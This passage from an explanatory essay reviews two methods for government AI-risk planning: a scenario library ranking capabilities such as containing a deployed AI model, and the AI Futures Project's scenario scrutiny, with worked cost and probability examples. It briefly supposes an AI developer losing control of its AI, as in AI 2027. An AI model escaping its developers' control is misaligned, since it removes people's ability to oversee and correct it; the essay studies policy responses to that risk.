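1. Collect varied scenarios of four kinds: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each kind, choose three yes-or-no factors, such as whether someone intends the harm, and look for a scenario for each of the eight combinations.
2. List government capabilities, each consisting of an action and a target, such as containing an AI model that is already in use.
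3. For each scenario, judge whether a capability is relevant, whether the government could use it without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. Then rate its effectiveness and its side effects on three-point scales.
4. Choose a decision rule and count how often each capability satisfies it. The "no-regret" rule, for instance, counts scenarios in which a capability helps without serious side effects.

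In a pilot by Mengesha and colleagues covering 13 of 65 capabilities, coordinating government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. If this holds up, officials could start on those two capabilities before they agree on probabilities or on how much risk to accept. But under a rule that counted only decisive capabilities, coordinating institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, compared with 32 percent for containing a deployed model. The researchers assigned the ratings themselves, with at most two raters for each capability, and describe the results as illustrative.

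The method still implicitly weights each type of threat by how many scenarios the library has about it. Suppose a library has eight cyber scenarios and 20 others. Capability A helps in six of the cyber scenarios and two of the others, or 29 percent. Capability B helps in one cyber scenario and eight of the others, or 32 percent, so it ranks higher. If the organisers add another eight cyber scenarios just like the first eight, A rises to 39 percent and B falls to 28. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that giving every scenario equal weight isn't neutral.

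Their ratings also leave out the price of each capability. A capability that helps in most scenarios may still cost more than it saves, so an official needs a break-even calculation before buying it. The method doesn't specify triggers either, so a department would have to combine it with something like Sarma and colleagues' indicators to know when to invest.

### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes a way to find out whether a policy that looks good in a table depends on something that doesn't exist. The policy's advocate writes a plausible, detailed scenario in which it makes the world better, repeatedly asking what would happen next and whether each government or company is acting in its own interests.

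The group found a gap in its own plans this way while writing a story in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development before either has a superhuman coder. Each country would need to check that the other was complying, but much of the technology for doing so did not exist. The group added a crash programme called "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story. The exercise also changed the group's real policy priorities.

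This discovery is useful because someone who only recommended "an international pause" might never have noticed the problem. But the need for a crash programme depends on the story's premises. If superhuman coders are 20 years away, ordinary research may produce the technology in time. The technology also won't lead to a pause if neither government wants one.

Scenario scrutiny can also make a good policy look useless. In the world of *AI 2027*, where two countries are racing and a company may be losing control of its AI, laws that make developers liable for harm do little at the decisive moment. But if the main danger is criminals misusing AI, the companies and courts will still exist after the harm, so the threat of lawsuits may make developers more careful. The AI Futures Project accepts this and warns that writers can become overconfident or too attached to a scenario. A reader added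 that leaders sometimes act out of pride or on a whim, so a story in which everyone follows their interests may be unrealistic too.

An auditor can reduce this dependence by testing the policy in several scenarios, including one written by somebody who rejects the first scenario's main premise. The auditor also has to put numbers on the story to compare the policy's benefit with its cost. Suppose a verification programme costs 2 billion euros and an AI catastrophe would cost 1 trillion. Suppose also that there is a 30 percent chance that both governments will want a pause they couldn't agree on without the verification technology, a 40 percent chance that the technology will then be ready in time, and a 50 percent chance that the pause will then prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. Multiplying these chances gives 6 percent, so the programme averts an expected 60 billion euros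 of damage if a catastrophe is coming. It breaks even if the probability of a catastrophe without it is 3.3 percent. If the chance that both governments want such a pause is only 10 percent, the break-even probability rises to 10 percent. The auditor can't learn from the scenario whether the 30 or the 10 percent estimate is right, because its writers decided that both governments would agree.
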